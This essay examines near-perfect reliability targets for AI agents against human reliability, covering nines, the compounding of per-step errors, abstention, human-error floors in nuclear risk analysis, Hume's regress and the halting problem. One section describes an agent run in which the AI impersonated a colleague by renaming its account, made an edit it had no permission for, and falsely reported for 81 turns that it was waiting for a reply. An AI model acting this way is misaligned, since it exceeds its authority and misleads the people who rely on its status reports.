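# Near-Perfect Reliability as a Target for AI Systems, and How It Compares with Human Reliability

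## What a claim of reliability says

Reliability is the probability that an agent does what its users require of it, on stated demands, under stated conditions, over a stated period. The agent may be a person, a machine or a piece of software, and a demand is one occasion on which it has to perform the task. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry have worked with the idea for decades. It matters more for AI now that companies give AI systems work that ends in an action, such as a purchase or a phone call, often with nobody checking it first.

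Some people want AI systems to be almost perfectly reliable, while others point out that people make mistakes too. In *New Paper*, a post about their research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that unsupervised work in high-stakes settings requires 99.9 to 99.999 percent reliability, and they doubt that systems built on large language models are on course to reach it. In *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, Shivam cites a Reuters account of internal posts at Meta, in which a vice-president reported that human callers succeeded 95 to 98 percent of the time in tests of a phone-calling assistant. The human callers did better than the AI did alone, but their success rate was still well below 99.9 percent.

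Comparing these figures doesn't show whether 97 percent is poor or 99.9 percent is excessive. One is a share of phone calls that ended as somebody wanted, and the other is a share of operations of an unspecified kind. Judging either figure requires a good deal more information about it.

### What has to stand next to the number

The standard wording comes from Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary. Its entry *reliability* (2015) defines the term as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval and under given conditions. The interval can be calendar time, operating cycles or distance, and according to a note to the entry, writers should always state the units. A second Electropedia entry, for *reliability* as a measure, defines it as the probability of performing this way. The US standards agency NIST uses the same wording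 for AI in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which is now under revision, and defines accuracy and robustness separately.

Adams writes in *Reliability*, a short NASA note, that a complete statement of reliability gives the probability, the intended function, the time and the conditions. His example is a radio navigation unit with a reliability of 0.9991 over the next 10 hours in flight, operating as its specification requires. Without the 10 hours, the figure of 0.9991 would have no definite meaning. Adams adds that the customer has to define the function, since people may disagree about whether the same result is a success.

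*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) presents the requirements as a "reliability triangle" of a definition of failure, a specification of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. Pan, Hong and Xie consider a claim invalid if any of the three is missing.

Failure is harder to define than it looks, and different definitions can lead to different reliability figures from the same log. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run by an AI agent, a language model that works through a task by calling software tools. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code, copy the code and start a server. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", asked somebody else the question, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. That run failed by any standard. If the wrong colleague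 had answered and the server had started, a tester who checked only the end state would have recorded a success, but one who also checked that every action was within the agent's authority would have recorded a failure, because nobody had allowed it to edit the user directory.

Pan and colleagues agree with the stricter tester. They count policy violations, unauthorized actions and privacy breaches as failures regardless of the final output. They also count a correct answer as a failure if it rests on invalid reasoning. Many buyers would not, which is a reason to write down the definition of failure before anyone starts counting.

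The operating conditions cover the intended users, the range of inputs, the tools the system relies on and whether anyone is trying to fool it. When a developer changes the model, the prompt or a tool, the affected parts need a new test because the old results may no longer hold. Evidence from a sample is also uncertain, and Adams criticizes his own figure of 0.9991 for lacking a confidence interval.

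Pan and colleagues specify all of this for the self-driving cars that four companies tested in California. The function is driving under the state's rules for testers, and the conditions are California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. A failure is a "disengagement", in which the car leaves autonomous mode. The evidence is the companies' mandatory reports of disengagements and the miles driven. The claim's weak spot is its definition of failure, since a disengagement is not a crash and the count leaves out dangerous driving that nobody interrupted.

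### Capability and average accuracy

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) highlights tasks where the same model succeeds on one run and fails on the next. Lack of skill cannot fully explain those failures. The gap between completing a task sometimes and completing it reliably can be wide. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the tasks AI agents completed 80 percent of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time.

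A benchmark score is usually an average over many tasks, so it doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds on each one. Suppose two agents both score 80 percent on a set of 100 tasks. The first solves the same 80 tasks on every attempt and never solves the other 20. The second has a 0.8 probability of solving any task on each attempt. If each agent attempts every task five times, and a task counts only when all five attempts succeed, the first still scores 80 percent, while the second drops to about 33 percent (0.8 to the fifth power). A user who knows which 20 tasks the first agent fails can rely on it for the rest, but the second agent can fail on any task.

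Averages mislead about hardware in the same way. Adams compares two products with the same mean life of 100 hours. If one product's failure times follow an exponential distribution, its reliability over a 10-hour mission is 0.905. If the other's follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40 hours, the figure is 0.988. The ranking changes with the length of the mission, and on these numbers the exponential product comes out ahead beyond about 121 hours.

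Benchmark averages have two further defects as evidence of reliability. The test tasks may differ from what the system will have to do in use, and the average counts every failure equally. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a success rate does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from a deleted file.

Writers on AI also use "reliability" in senses other than the engineers'. Rabanser and colleagues use it for a profile of an agent's behavior, including whether the agent behaves the same way across repeated runs, withstands small disturbances and recognizes its own likely errors. They designed their measures to be independent of the success rate. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the word only for the probability that all repeated runs of one task succeed. Both are worth measuring, but engineers write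 their targets as a probability of success on a demand, and a finding that "reliability" in either of these other senses has barely improved does not by itself mean that this probability has barely improved.

### Nines and their units

Engineers describe high success rates by counting nines. Two nines is 99 percent, or one failure in 100 demands; three nines is 99.9 percent, or one in 1,000; five nines is one in 100,000. Each extra nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures. The last nines barely change the percentage but are hard to obtain. Andrej Karpathy, who spent about five years at Tesla, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*) that a demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine, and that every further nine takes the same amount of work again. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect something similar for AI agents.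 Both views are based on experience rather than measurement.

A count of nines is meaningless without its unit. In the Californian data, Waymo's cars had 0.083 disengagements per 1,000 miles. If the risk is the same on every mile, a Waymo car completed 99.99 percent of single miles without a disengagement (four nines), 99.9 percent of ten-mile trips (three nines) and 99.2 percent of hundred-mile days (two nines).

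Raw counts are an even worse measure of reliability because they don't account for distance driven. Of the four companies, Waymo reported the most disengagements, 224, but had the lowest rate per mile. Zoox reported 58 but had driven far less, so its rate was the highest, about seven times Waymo's.

Converting a failure rate from one unit to another requires information about how the system is used. Converting failures per mile to failures per hour requires the average speed, and converting failures per hour to failures per task requires the length of a task. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That target cannot be compared with an office agent's three nines per task until someone has determined how many hours a task takes and which of the agent's errors are catastrophic. The number of failures also depends on volume. At three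 nines per task, a service that handles a million tasks a day fails a thousand times a day.

"Per step" is the hardest unit to define. The agent that renamed its account took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two of them, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single count of steps measures how long a task is. Retries also distort the count, since repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

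### From steps to whole tasks

Long tasks need their own conversion. Suppose a task has n steps, all of them necessary, and each fails with probability p independently of the others. The reliability of the whole task is then

R = (1 − p)^n

With 99.9 percent success per step, a task of 1,000 steps succeeds with probability 0.999^1000, about 37 percent. For the whole task to succeed 99 percent of the time, the failure rate per step can be at most 1 − 0.99^(1/1000), or about one in 100,000. When failure rates are small, you can approximate this limit by dividing the failure rate allowed for the task by the number of steps.

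| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

Multiplying the number of steps in a task by ten lowers the reliability of the whole task by about one nine, for example from 99.9% to 99%. An agent can therefore look excellent at each step and still rarely finish a long task.

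However, the formula makes strong assumptions, including that every error is fatal. Agents sometimes notice and repair their errors. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with invented numbers. An agent makes an error on 3 percent of steps, and while the error remains uncorrected, each further step has a 5 percent chance of permanently ruining the task. If the agent cannot recover, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If it has a 25 percent chance of repairing an outstanding error at each step, about six in ten survive, even though it makes new errors at the same rate.

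The formula also uses the same p for every step, but whether p stays constant for AI agents is an open question. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a constant risk per minute of human working time might explain how success falls with task length, which would give each agent a half-life, like a radioactive substance. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that both conclusions rest on a curve of success against task length, which cannot show which is right because it pools different tasks. If some tasks are much harder for the agent than others of the same length, the successes at great lengths come mostly from the easy ones, and the pooled risk seems to decline even if it is constant or rising within every task. Repeated runs of the same task provide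 some of the missing information, and runs of one task at several lengths would provide more.

Experiments that score each step can show whether the risk of error stays constant during a run. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), success fell with task length roughly as the formula predicts for most combinations of model and task, but accuracy per step dropped from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. The tasks were artificial and the models are now old, so the figures should not be generalized. The results do show that success can fall with length as the formula predicts even when the risk per step is not constant. The formula is useful for turning a target for a whole task into a rough error allowance per step, but it is a poor forecast. Anyone who needs to know how often 1,000-step tasks succeed should test tasks of that length.

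### Abstention, coverage and calibration

An agent can often abstain instead of succeeding or failing, either by declining to act or by passing the case to someone else. In the Meta test that Shivam describes, the AI assistant can hand a request to a trained person, who makes the call.

Pan and colleagues count a system's behaviour as reliable when it detects that its reasoning is unsupported and passes the case on instead of inventing a conclusion. That seems right for a single case, but it fails as the only scoring rule, because a system that abstained every time would have a perfect record and be useless. Scoring every abstention as a failure is no better, because a wrong guess would then score no worse than abstaining.

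So a target needs both an error rate on the cases the system handles and a coverage figure, the share of cases on which it does not abstain. Suppose one system handles all of 1,000 cases and gets 30 wrong. A more cautious system handles 800, gets 4 wrong, and leaves 200 to a person. The cautious system has an error rate of 0.5 percent at 80 percent coverage. Whether using it leads to fewer errors overall depends on the person. If the person gets 3 percent of the 200 wrong, that adds 6 errors, for a total of 10 in 1,000, compared with 30 for the first system. But the cases passed on are likely to be the hard ones, so the person's error rate on them will probably be higher than usual.

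Systems with similar accuracy can differ in coverage. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same target of 76 percent accuracy, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases and the other 29.6 percent. That difference matters more to whoever pays the reviewers than the difference in accuracy. Abstaining is also not always safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's records may leave them in a worse state than one that finishes with a small error, and a self-driving car at speed has no risk-free way to abstain.

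Knowing when to abstain depends on calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. Calibration alone is not enough for deciding when to abstain, because a system that is right 80 percent of the time and states 80 percent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is no help in choosing which answers to check.

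## Whether any agent, human or machine, can be 100 percent reliable

A claim that an agent is "100 percent reliable" can mean three things, even when it specifies the demands, the conditions and what counts as failure. The agent may have a finite record with no failures, it may have a zero probability of failing on a demand of the specified kind, or it may be infallible, meaning that it could not fail under any circumstances. Clean records are common, and some programs can have a zero probability of failure on some tasks. Infallibility is probably unattainable for both people and machines.

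### Three readings of "100 percent"

A cashier who gives the right change to all 200 customers in a day has a 100 percent record for that day, but may still make a mistake the next day. Even a perfect score on a test of 1,000 tasks doesn't prove that an agent is 100 percent reliable, because an agent that is 99.9 percent reliable has a 37 percent chance of getting one.

A failure probability of zero covers future demands as well as past ones, but only within the stated operating conditions, whereas infallibility covers all conditions. An example from *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) helps to show the difference. Java's standard libraries included a binary search routine, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part still to be searched. After nine years, programmers discovered that it could fail on very large lists. The routine located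 the middle of a list by adding two positions together, and on a long enough list the sum was too big for the computer's fixed-size integers. The bug added nothing to the probability of failure for someone who only searched lists of under a million entries, even though the routine was not infallible.

### A proved program on a closed task

The logic of some programs can be shown to have exactly zero chance of giving a wrong answer. One example is a program that has to return the larger of two whole numbers between 0 and 255. There are 65,536 possible pairs, each with one right answer, so a tester can run the program on all of them. A mathematician can instead prove from the program's text that the answer is always right, which also works when there are too many inputs to try.

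So the second reading of "100 percent" is attainable, at least for a program's logic on a closed task, where the set of possible demands is fixed and each has a settled right answer. Some precisely defined tasks are still beyond any program. The halting problem is an example, because no program can correctly determine for every program and input whether that program will eventually stop.

The program's users depend on the computer that runs it as well as on its logic, and computers have faults. Ord and colleagues mention the Intel Pentium error of 1993, which affected the arithmetic of three to five million processors. A program with flawless logic could have produced a wrong number on one of those machines.

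A proof establishes that a program meets its specification, but the specification may not describe what the users need. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because control software from Lockheed Martin used imperial units while the NASA software connected to it expected metric units. The spacecraft would still have been lost if each team had proved its program correct against a specification in its own units.

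Another program, called a proof checker, usually checks long proofs, and it may have bugs of its own. Its developers can reduce the risk of accepting a bad proof, but not eliminate it, by keeping the checker small enough for people to inspect or by running the proof through a second checker that a different team wrote. A valid proof can also rest on a false assumption about the machine. If a mathematician had proved the Java routine correct by assuming that integers have no size limit, the proof would have been valid, but the routine would still have failed on very long lists.

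Ambiguous cases prevent the task from being closed in the first place. Suppose the program has to decide whether a customer's email is a complaint. Two competent managers could disagree about "I suppose the delivery was fine in the end". Until someone writes a rule that covers this message, neither answer counts as a success or a failure, so a success rate of 100 percent has no definite meaning. The company could exclude such messages from the operating conditions or accept any answer that a reasonable manager might give, and the same program would get different scores under the two policies.

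### Floors under human error

Nobody can prove that a person will act correctly, since a person has no program text to reason about, but nuclear engineers still need to estimate how likely people are to fail. In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the ways an accident could develop at a plant and estimate how often each would occur. Many of these accidents happen only if the operators also fail at a task. For each such failure, the analysts need a human error probability, which is the estimated chance that a person or crew fails at a specified task when it is needed.

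The estimates can become very small, especially when an accident requires several human failures. If three independent failures each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance of all three is one in a billion. Few engineers believe that any crew is that dependable, so many analysts set a minimum value for the estimate.

The best-known lower limit for estimates of human failure comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2005). It suggests that analysts should not put the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence below about 1 in 100,000 unless they can justify a lower figure. It explains that analysts can hardly rule out shared causes that they don't usually model, such as a heart attack. According to the same guidance, most single failures after an accident has begun can be expected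 to have probabilities between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000.

MERMOS, another method of human reliability analysis, has its floor built into the formula:

P(failure) = sum of P(each identified way of failing) + P(residual)

Even when analysts can find no way for a crew to fail, they assign it a residual probability of failure to account for ways they haven't thought of. According to EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010), this probability is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 in practice.

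The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the American power industry, reviews these and other floors in its report and concludes that "none is grounded on objective evidence". The floors reflect what their authors expect of operators. EPRI adds that this is unavoidable because nobody can model unknown causes, so analysts must rely on assumptions and expert judgment.

The same is true of the floors that EPRI itself proposes. For a simple action under time pressure or distraction, it suggests 1 in 10,000, which it chose to be somewhat lower than the typical failure probability of the equipment. This keeps human error from outweighing equipment faults in the analysis, but the value is not based on how well people perform. For a familiar action with ample time and many indications that it is needed, EPRI suggests 1 in a million and describes failure as "almost inconceivable".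 It would also let the analyst argue instead that the probability is negligible.

When EPRI surveyed American utilities, four of the seven responses reported no floor, or minimum probability, for single human failures. The other three reported floors of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Methodological Differences in Human Reliability Analysis*, note that different methods can also give different error probabilities for the same scenario.

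There are also objections to using floors at all. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, suspect that the NRC meant its figure to prompt analysts to look again for a shared cause, although people have often read it as an absolute limit. Treating it as absolute can distort the total risk. If the floor in two accident sequences represents the same event, such as a heart attack in the control room, an analyst who adds the sequences together counts that event twice. A floor also doesn't help anyone make the plant safer, because it represents causes that nobody has identified.

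Presley and colleagues, however, list known influences that the usual methods leave out, such as a poor safety culture or a crew member's sudden illness. These may set a fundamental limit on how well a crew can perform, but Presley and colleagues are uncertain whether such a limit exists and how large it would be. The floors are best understood as rules about how low an estimate analysts are willing to defend, not as evidence that no crew can do better than 1 in 100,000.

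### An attempt to measure the floor

Some analysts have tried to find evidence for a minimum human error probability. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) recount in *Statistical Evidence of Minimum Human Error Probability for a Single Emergency Event* that earlier American guidance cited a cardiac death rate of one in a million per hour for men in their 40s and 50s as a basis for a minimum of 1 in 100,000. At that rate, one man's risk would take ten hours to reach 1 in 100,000. Kim and colleagues also point out that control rooms usually have several operators, so the others might make up for the loss of one.

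A study from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute examined a type of error that the usual methods mostly ignore, in which operators following a written procedure operate equipment that the procedure doesn't mention. These extra actions are usually harmless habits, such as checking the state of a device, but occasionally they make an accident worse. Because this can happen however well the crew carries out the required steps, the rate of harmful extra actions might serve as a floor for human error in general.

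The researchers observed licensed crews in 107 emergency simulations, which lasted 2,362 minutes in total. The crews performed two harmful unprescribed operations. In one, an operator stopped a pump that was supplying emergency cooling water, and the instructor ended the episode before anyone tried to correct the mistake. In the other, an operator opened a steam release valve connected to a damaged steam generator, then noticed the mistake and corrected it.

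Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model for counts of rare events and obtained a nominal rate of 4.4 harmful operations per 10,000 minutes. The rate was about 26 times higher when an inexperienced crew faced an accident with conflicting goals. They then estimated how often an error would go uncorrected. The crew might notice the error, as might an advisor who checks the plant's safety functions every 15 minutes or a new crew that takes over after eight hours. The chance that each of these checks misses the error depends on the time margin, which is the time available minus the time the task needs.

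| Time margin | Crew misses it | Advisor misses it | New shift misses it | Floor for a 30-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 minutes | 1 | 1 | 1 | about 1 in 76 |
| 5 to 15 minutes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | about 1 in 300 |
| 15 to 30 minutes | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| 30 minutes to 8 hours | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| Over 8 hours | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.034 | about 1 in 88,000 |

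Each floor is the nominal rate multiplied by the three probabilities of a miss and by 30 minutes. The study gives the 30-minute result only for margins of over eight hours, and the other rows come from applying the same multiplication to its rates per minute. The 1 in 88,000 result is close to the floor that the NRC suggested, but it holds only for crews with more than eight hours to spare. With half an hour or less to spare, the same method gives a floor of at least about 1 in 1,100.

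The researchers consider their data too sparse for firm conclusions. With only two errors to analyze, they had to rely on expert judgment to choose the explanatory factors. They took the chances of a miss by the crew and the advisor from rules in a 1983 handbook, and they say there is too little empirical evidence for those rules. They also doubt whether an unprescribed operation should always count as a failure of the task.

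The evidence is thin. The published coefficients imply that one of the two errors occurred in about 88 minutes of simulation with an inexperienced crew and conflicting goals, and the other in the remaining 2,270 minutes or so. The nominal rate is therefore based on a single error. At 95 percent confidence, one error in 2,270 minutes is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 25 per 10,000 minutes. Neither of the operators who made these errors had experience running a commercial plant, so even the nominal rate comes from a beginner's mistake. The agreement with the NRC's figure may well be a coincidence.

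### Fallibilism and Hume's regress

All these floors reflect a suspicion that there is always some cause of failure nobody has thought of. Fallibilism is a more general form of this idea in philosophy. It holds that people can have good reasons for a belief, and can even know that it is true, without being able to rule out every possibility of error. Fallibilism differs from skepticism, which concludes that people know little or nothing. A fallibilist can be very confident that a bridge will hold while admitting that the engineers could have made a mistake.

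In "Of scepticism with regard to reason", a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume argues that "all knowledge degenerates into probability", even in mathematics. The rules of mathematics are certain and infallible, he says, but the people who apply them make mistakes, so a careful person must also consider how often their own reasoning has gone wrong before. Hume observes that a mathematician becomes more confident in a new proof with every rereading, and more confident still when friends and then the learned world approve it. Merchants also don't rely on the accountant's skill alone, and set up their accounts to give extra protection against error.

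Hume applies the same reasoning to the simplest sums. A long addition consists of many small ones, so if each small addition were completely certain, the total would be too. Since nobody is completely certain of a long total, he concludes that even the addition of two single numbers falls short of certainty. By the formula for long tasks, an accountant who gets 99 percent of thousand-step additions right makes a mistake on about one step in 100,000, a very small error rate that still supports Hume's conclusion.

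After estimating how reliable their reasoning is, the careful person notices that the estimate is also fallible reasoning. It needs a second estimate to correct it, which needs a third, in an endless regress. Hume assumes that every round removes some of the original confidence and that nothing finite can survive endless reductions. If so, anyone who followed reason all the way would end up believing nothing.

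But an endless series of reductions doesn't have to reduce confidence to zero. Suppose the first doubt removes a tenth of your confidence, the second a hundredth of what remains, the third a thousandth, and so on. Your confidence never falls below 89 percent of where it started. If every doubt removed a tenth of what remained, less than 1 percent would be left after 50 rounds. In general, some confidence remains if the fractions removed are all below one and have a finite sum. Hume gives no reason to think that their sum is infinite.

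It isn't clear that every new doubt should lower confidence. An accountant who is 90 percent sure that her total is right may realize that she is bad at judging her own accuracy. The 90 percent might then be too high, but it might equally be too low.

*Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise* reports that most commentators have judged the argument to be badly flawed, usually at the step where confidence keeps shrinking. The essay defends Hume, arguing that his "probability" concerns connections between ideas in the mind and that his critics misread it as a number attached to a statement. Even if that is right and the arithmetic above doesn't refute what Hume meant, it does refute the claim that endless doubts about a numerical probability must reduce it to zero. That claim matters here because reliability targets are numerical probabilities.

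Hume didn't expect his argument to stop anyone from believing things. He thought nature compels people to judge as it compels them to breathe, and that the mind cannot follow such strained reasoning for long. He presented the argument to show that belief depends more on custom and feeling than on reason. His starting observation, that any check on an agent is the work of another fallible agent, is the part that still applies to reliability.

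### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues turned a similar observation into a formula. They were writing about catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely, but it works for any very small probability of failure. Let X be the failure and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The symbol ¬ means "not", and the vertical bar means "given that". Then

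P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

An expert's report gives only P(X | A), the probability of failure if the argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion. You estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million for the second half of the formula. That is a thousand times the report's figure, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

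The same reasoning applies to a claim that failure is impossible. The claim sets P(X | A) at zero, but P(X) remains above zero as long as the argument might be flawed and failure would then be possible. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could destroy the Earth. It concludes that the upper limit on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

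It is hard to say how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues divide the question into whether the theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. If each of these conditions had a 99 percent chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the whole argument would have about a 97 percent chance of being sound.

One study of biomedical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retractions understate the number of serious flaws because many flawed papers are never withdrawn. For arithmetic slips, a reasonable guess is 1 in 1,000 simple calculations, based partly on the finding that hospital staff get between 1 and 2 percent of drug doses wrong. These figures come from other fields and may not fit an engineering argument,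 but an error rate anywhere near one in a billion seems very unlikely for a human argument of any length.

Ord and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that doubt about an argument could lower the probability of failure as easily as raise it. They accept this for ordinary probabilities, and it is also the problem with Hume's regress. But when the estimated probability is already close to zero, it has hardly any room to fall, so a flaw in the argument will almost always mean the true probability is higher.

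The second objection is that the situation is hopeless, since any new argument could also be flawed. They reply that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt even though it can't remove it. If each of two independent arguments has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example above, the total probability would fall from about one in a million to about two in a billion. This works only if the arguments are independent, and two arguments that rely on the same theory or data may fail together.

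Suppose a supplier calculates that a system fails once in a million demands, but you think there is a 1 percent chance that the calculation is wrong and the system fails once in 1,000 demands. The formula then gives a probability of failure of about 11 in a million. The supplier could improve the system further without lowering that number much. Stronger or additional evidence that the calculation is right would lower it much more.

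In these examples, P(X) measures how likely someone should consider a failure, given their evidence, so their doubts do not make the system itself any worse. If the proof for the program that picks the larger number is sound, the program's logic is 100 percent reliable, even though nobody can rule out every possible error in the proof.

### Whether an unreachable limit makes sense as a target

Infallibility is pointless as a pass mark because every candidate would fail. A test could instead require a record without failures, but a candidate could then improve its chances by taking a shorter test.

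Perfect reliability is useful as one end of a scale, even if no agent can reach it. Nobody can cool an object to absolute zero, but physicists still measure temperature from it and can say which of two objects is colder. Similarly, a system that fails once in 10,000 demands is closer to perfect than one that fails once in 1,000, if both figures refer to the same demands and the same definition of failure.

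The fact that no human is perfect is also a fair reply to a demand for infallibility, but it doesn't answer a demand for 99.9 percent reliability. Even if every agent has some chance of failing, this doesn't establish a lowest possible failure rate, because for any rate above zero there is a smaller one that is also above zero. Establishing a minimum would require facts about people or machines, and the Korean study shows how hard such facts are to obtain.

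"Near-perfect" becomes a usable target once it has a number, such as at most one failure in 10,000 demands under stated conditions, because we can then ask whether a given person or machine meets it. The number also determines how strong the supporting argument has to be. In the supplier example, the possibility of a bad calculation contributed about 1 failure in 100,000 demands. That would use up 1 percent of the failures permitted by a target of 1 in 1,000, but it would be ten times the total permitted by a target of 1 in a million, even if the system itself made no mistakes.

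## What the halting problem rules out and what it leaves open

The halting problem is the task of determining, from the text of any program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s led to a proof that no program can do this correctly in every case. This result is too narrow to show that AI systems can never be fully reliable, though people sometimes cite it as proof of that.

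### The proof

Running a program settles whether it will stop only if it does stop. If it is still running after a year, it might stop the next day or never. *CWM* (2025), a paper about a language model for code, points out that nobody can observe in finite time that a program runs forever. A checker therefore has to reason about the program instead of just running it.

Suppose somebody has written a checker, H, that accepts the text of any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly outputs either "halts" or "runs forever". This assumption leads to a contradiction in five steps.

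1. A program's text is a string of characters, so it can serve as input to a program, including the same program. A word counter can count the words in its own code.
2. A programmer uses H to write a new program, D. Given the text of a program P, D calls H to find out whether P halts when its input is P's own text.
3. D then does the opposite. If H outputs "halts", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops at once.
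4. The programmer runs D with D's own text as the input, so D calls H to find out whether this very run will halt.
5. If H outputs "halts", D runs forever. If H outputs "runs forever", D halts. H is wrong either way.

So H cannot exist. Because the argument doesn't depend on how H works, it covers a neural network running on a computer as well as a conventional program.

D contains H, so every checker has its own D. A different checker may well give the right answer about D, but a programmer can use that checker to build another program on which it fails. No single checker can be right about every program and input. For any one program and input, though, a correct checker exists, because either a program that always prints "halts" or one that always prints "runs forever" will be right.

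A checker that always answers must also be wrong about infinitely many cases. If it were wrong about only a finite number, adding a list of corrections would make it perfect, which is impossible.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to almost everything a program might do. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem as every non-trivial semantic property of programs being undecidable. A property is semantic if it concerns a program's behaviour rather than its text, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Printing the customer's password is a semantic property, while containing the word *while* is a property of the text and is easy to check.

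Whether a program ever prints the password is undecidable, because a perfect checker for this could solve the halting problem. Given any program P and input I, we can write a program Q that runs P on I with printing switched off, then prints the password. Q prints the password exactly when P halts, so checking Q would show whether P halts. The theorem also covers whether a given AI agent ever takes an unauthorized action, which matters to buyers.

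### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a checker that accepts every program, always answers, and is never wrong. A checker can meet any two of these conditions.

A checker could accept only programs that never repeat a step, all of which halt. Alternatively, it could accept only programs that run with a fixed amount of memory and no further input. Such a program either halts or returns to an earlier state and then repeats forever, so in principle the checker can detect which happens by tracking the program's states. This is of limited help in practice because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states.

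A checker could also answer every time and sometimes be wrong. Its error rate then depends on which programs people give it, and the halting problem sets no minimum for the programs that people want to check. Sultan and colleagues, for example, used 2,328 programs from the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification, of which 65.6 percent halt on every input. A checker that always outputs "halts" would be right for about two-thirds of them, and one that had memorized the answers would make no errors.

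Finally, a checker could avoid errors by abstaining whenever it has no proof. Termination provers, which programmers use to find endless loops, work this way. One way to prove that a loop ends is to find a quantity that falls on every round and cannot fall forever. If a loop subtracts 1 from a positive whole number n until n reaches 0, n is such a quantity. Another loop halves n when it is even, replaces it with 3n + 1 when it is odd, and stops at 1. Starting from 7, n climbs as high as 52 before reaching 1. No quantity obviously falls on every round of this loop, so a prover may have to answer "unknown".

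UAutomizer, for example, represents a program's possible runs as paths through a network of states and uses a logic solver to eliminate the paths that no actual run could follow. If a prover's reasoning is sound and its code has no bugs, every definite answer it gives is correct. PROTON, which won the competition's termination category, does not require a proof for every answer. Its method for detecting endless loops is sound, but Sultan and colleagues describe its fallback checks for termination only as "high-confidence".

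The competition's scoring encourages abstention. A tool gets 2 points for correctly reporting that a program terminates, and 1 for correctly reporting that it doesn't and supplying valid evidence. It gets 0 for answering "unknown", loses 16 for wrongly reporting an endless loop, and loses 32 for wrongly reporting termination. A definite answer therefore raises the expected score only if it is more than about 94 percent likely to be right. Ignoring the competition's weighting of categories, the checker that always outputs "halts" would score about −22,600, compared with 0 for one that always abstains.

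Sultan and colleagues also scored several language models on these programs. GPT-4o scored −5,145 with one answer per program. They then took ten answers per program and recorded "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed, which raised the score to 546. Under the same rule, GPT-5 abstained on 3 percent of programs and scored 3,520, second only to PROTON. Agreement is weaker evidence than proof, though, because a model can make the same mistake ten times. UAutomizer could validate GPT-5's evidence for only 41 percent of the programs that the model correctly identified as possibly nonterminating.

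### Turing, Lucas and Penrose

In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in 1947, Turing discussed the objection that such theorems prevent machines from being intelligent. He replied that a machine that must never be wrong will sometimes give no answer, but its designers could let it give occasional wrong answers instead. He said that human mathematicians also make blunders when they try new methods, and that machines should be judged as leniently. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", but that the theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that is not expected to be infallible.

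Turing's conclusion follows from the theorems only if intelligence requires an answer to every question. A sound termination prover never gives a wrong answer, yet it can do work that many programmers would find difficult.

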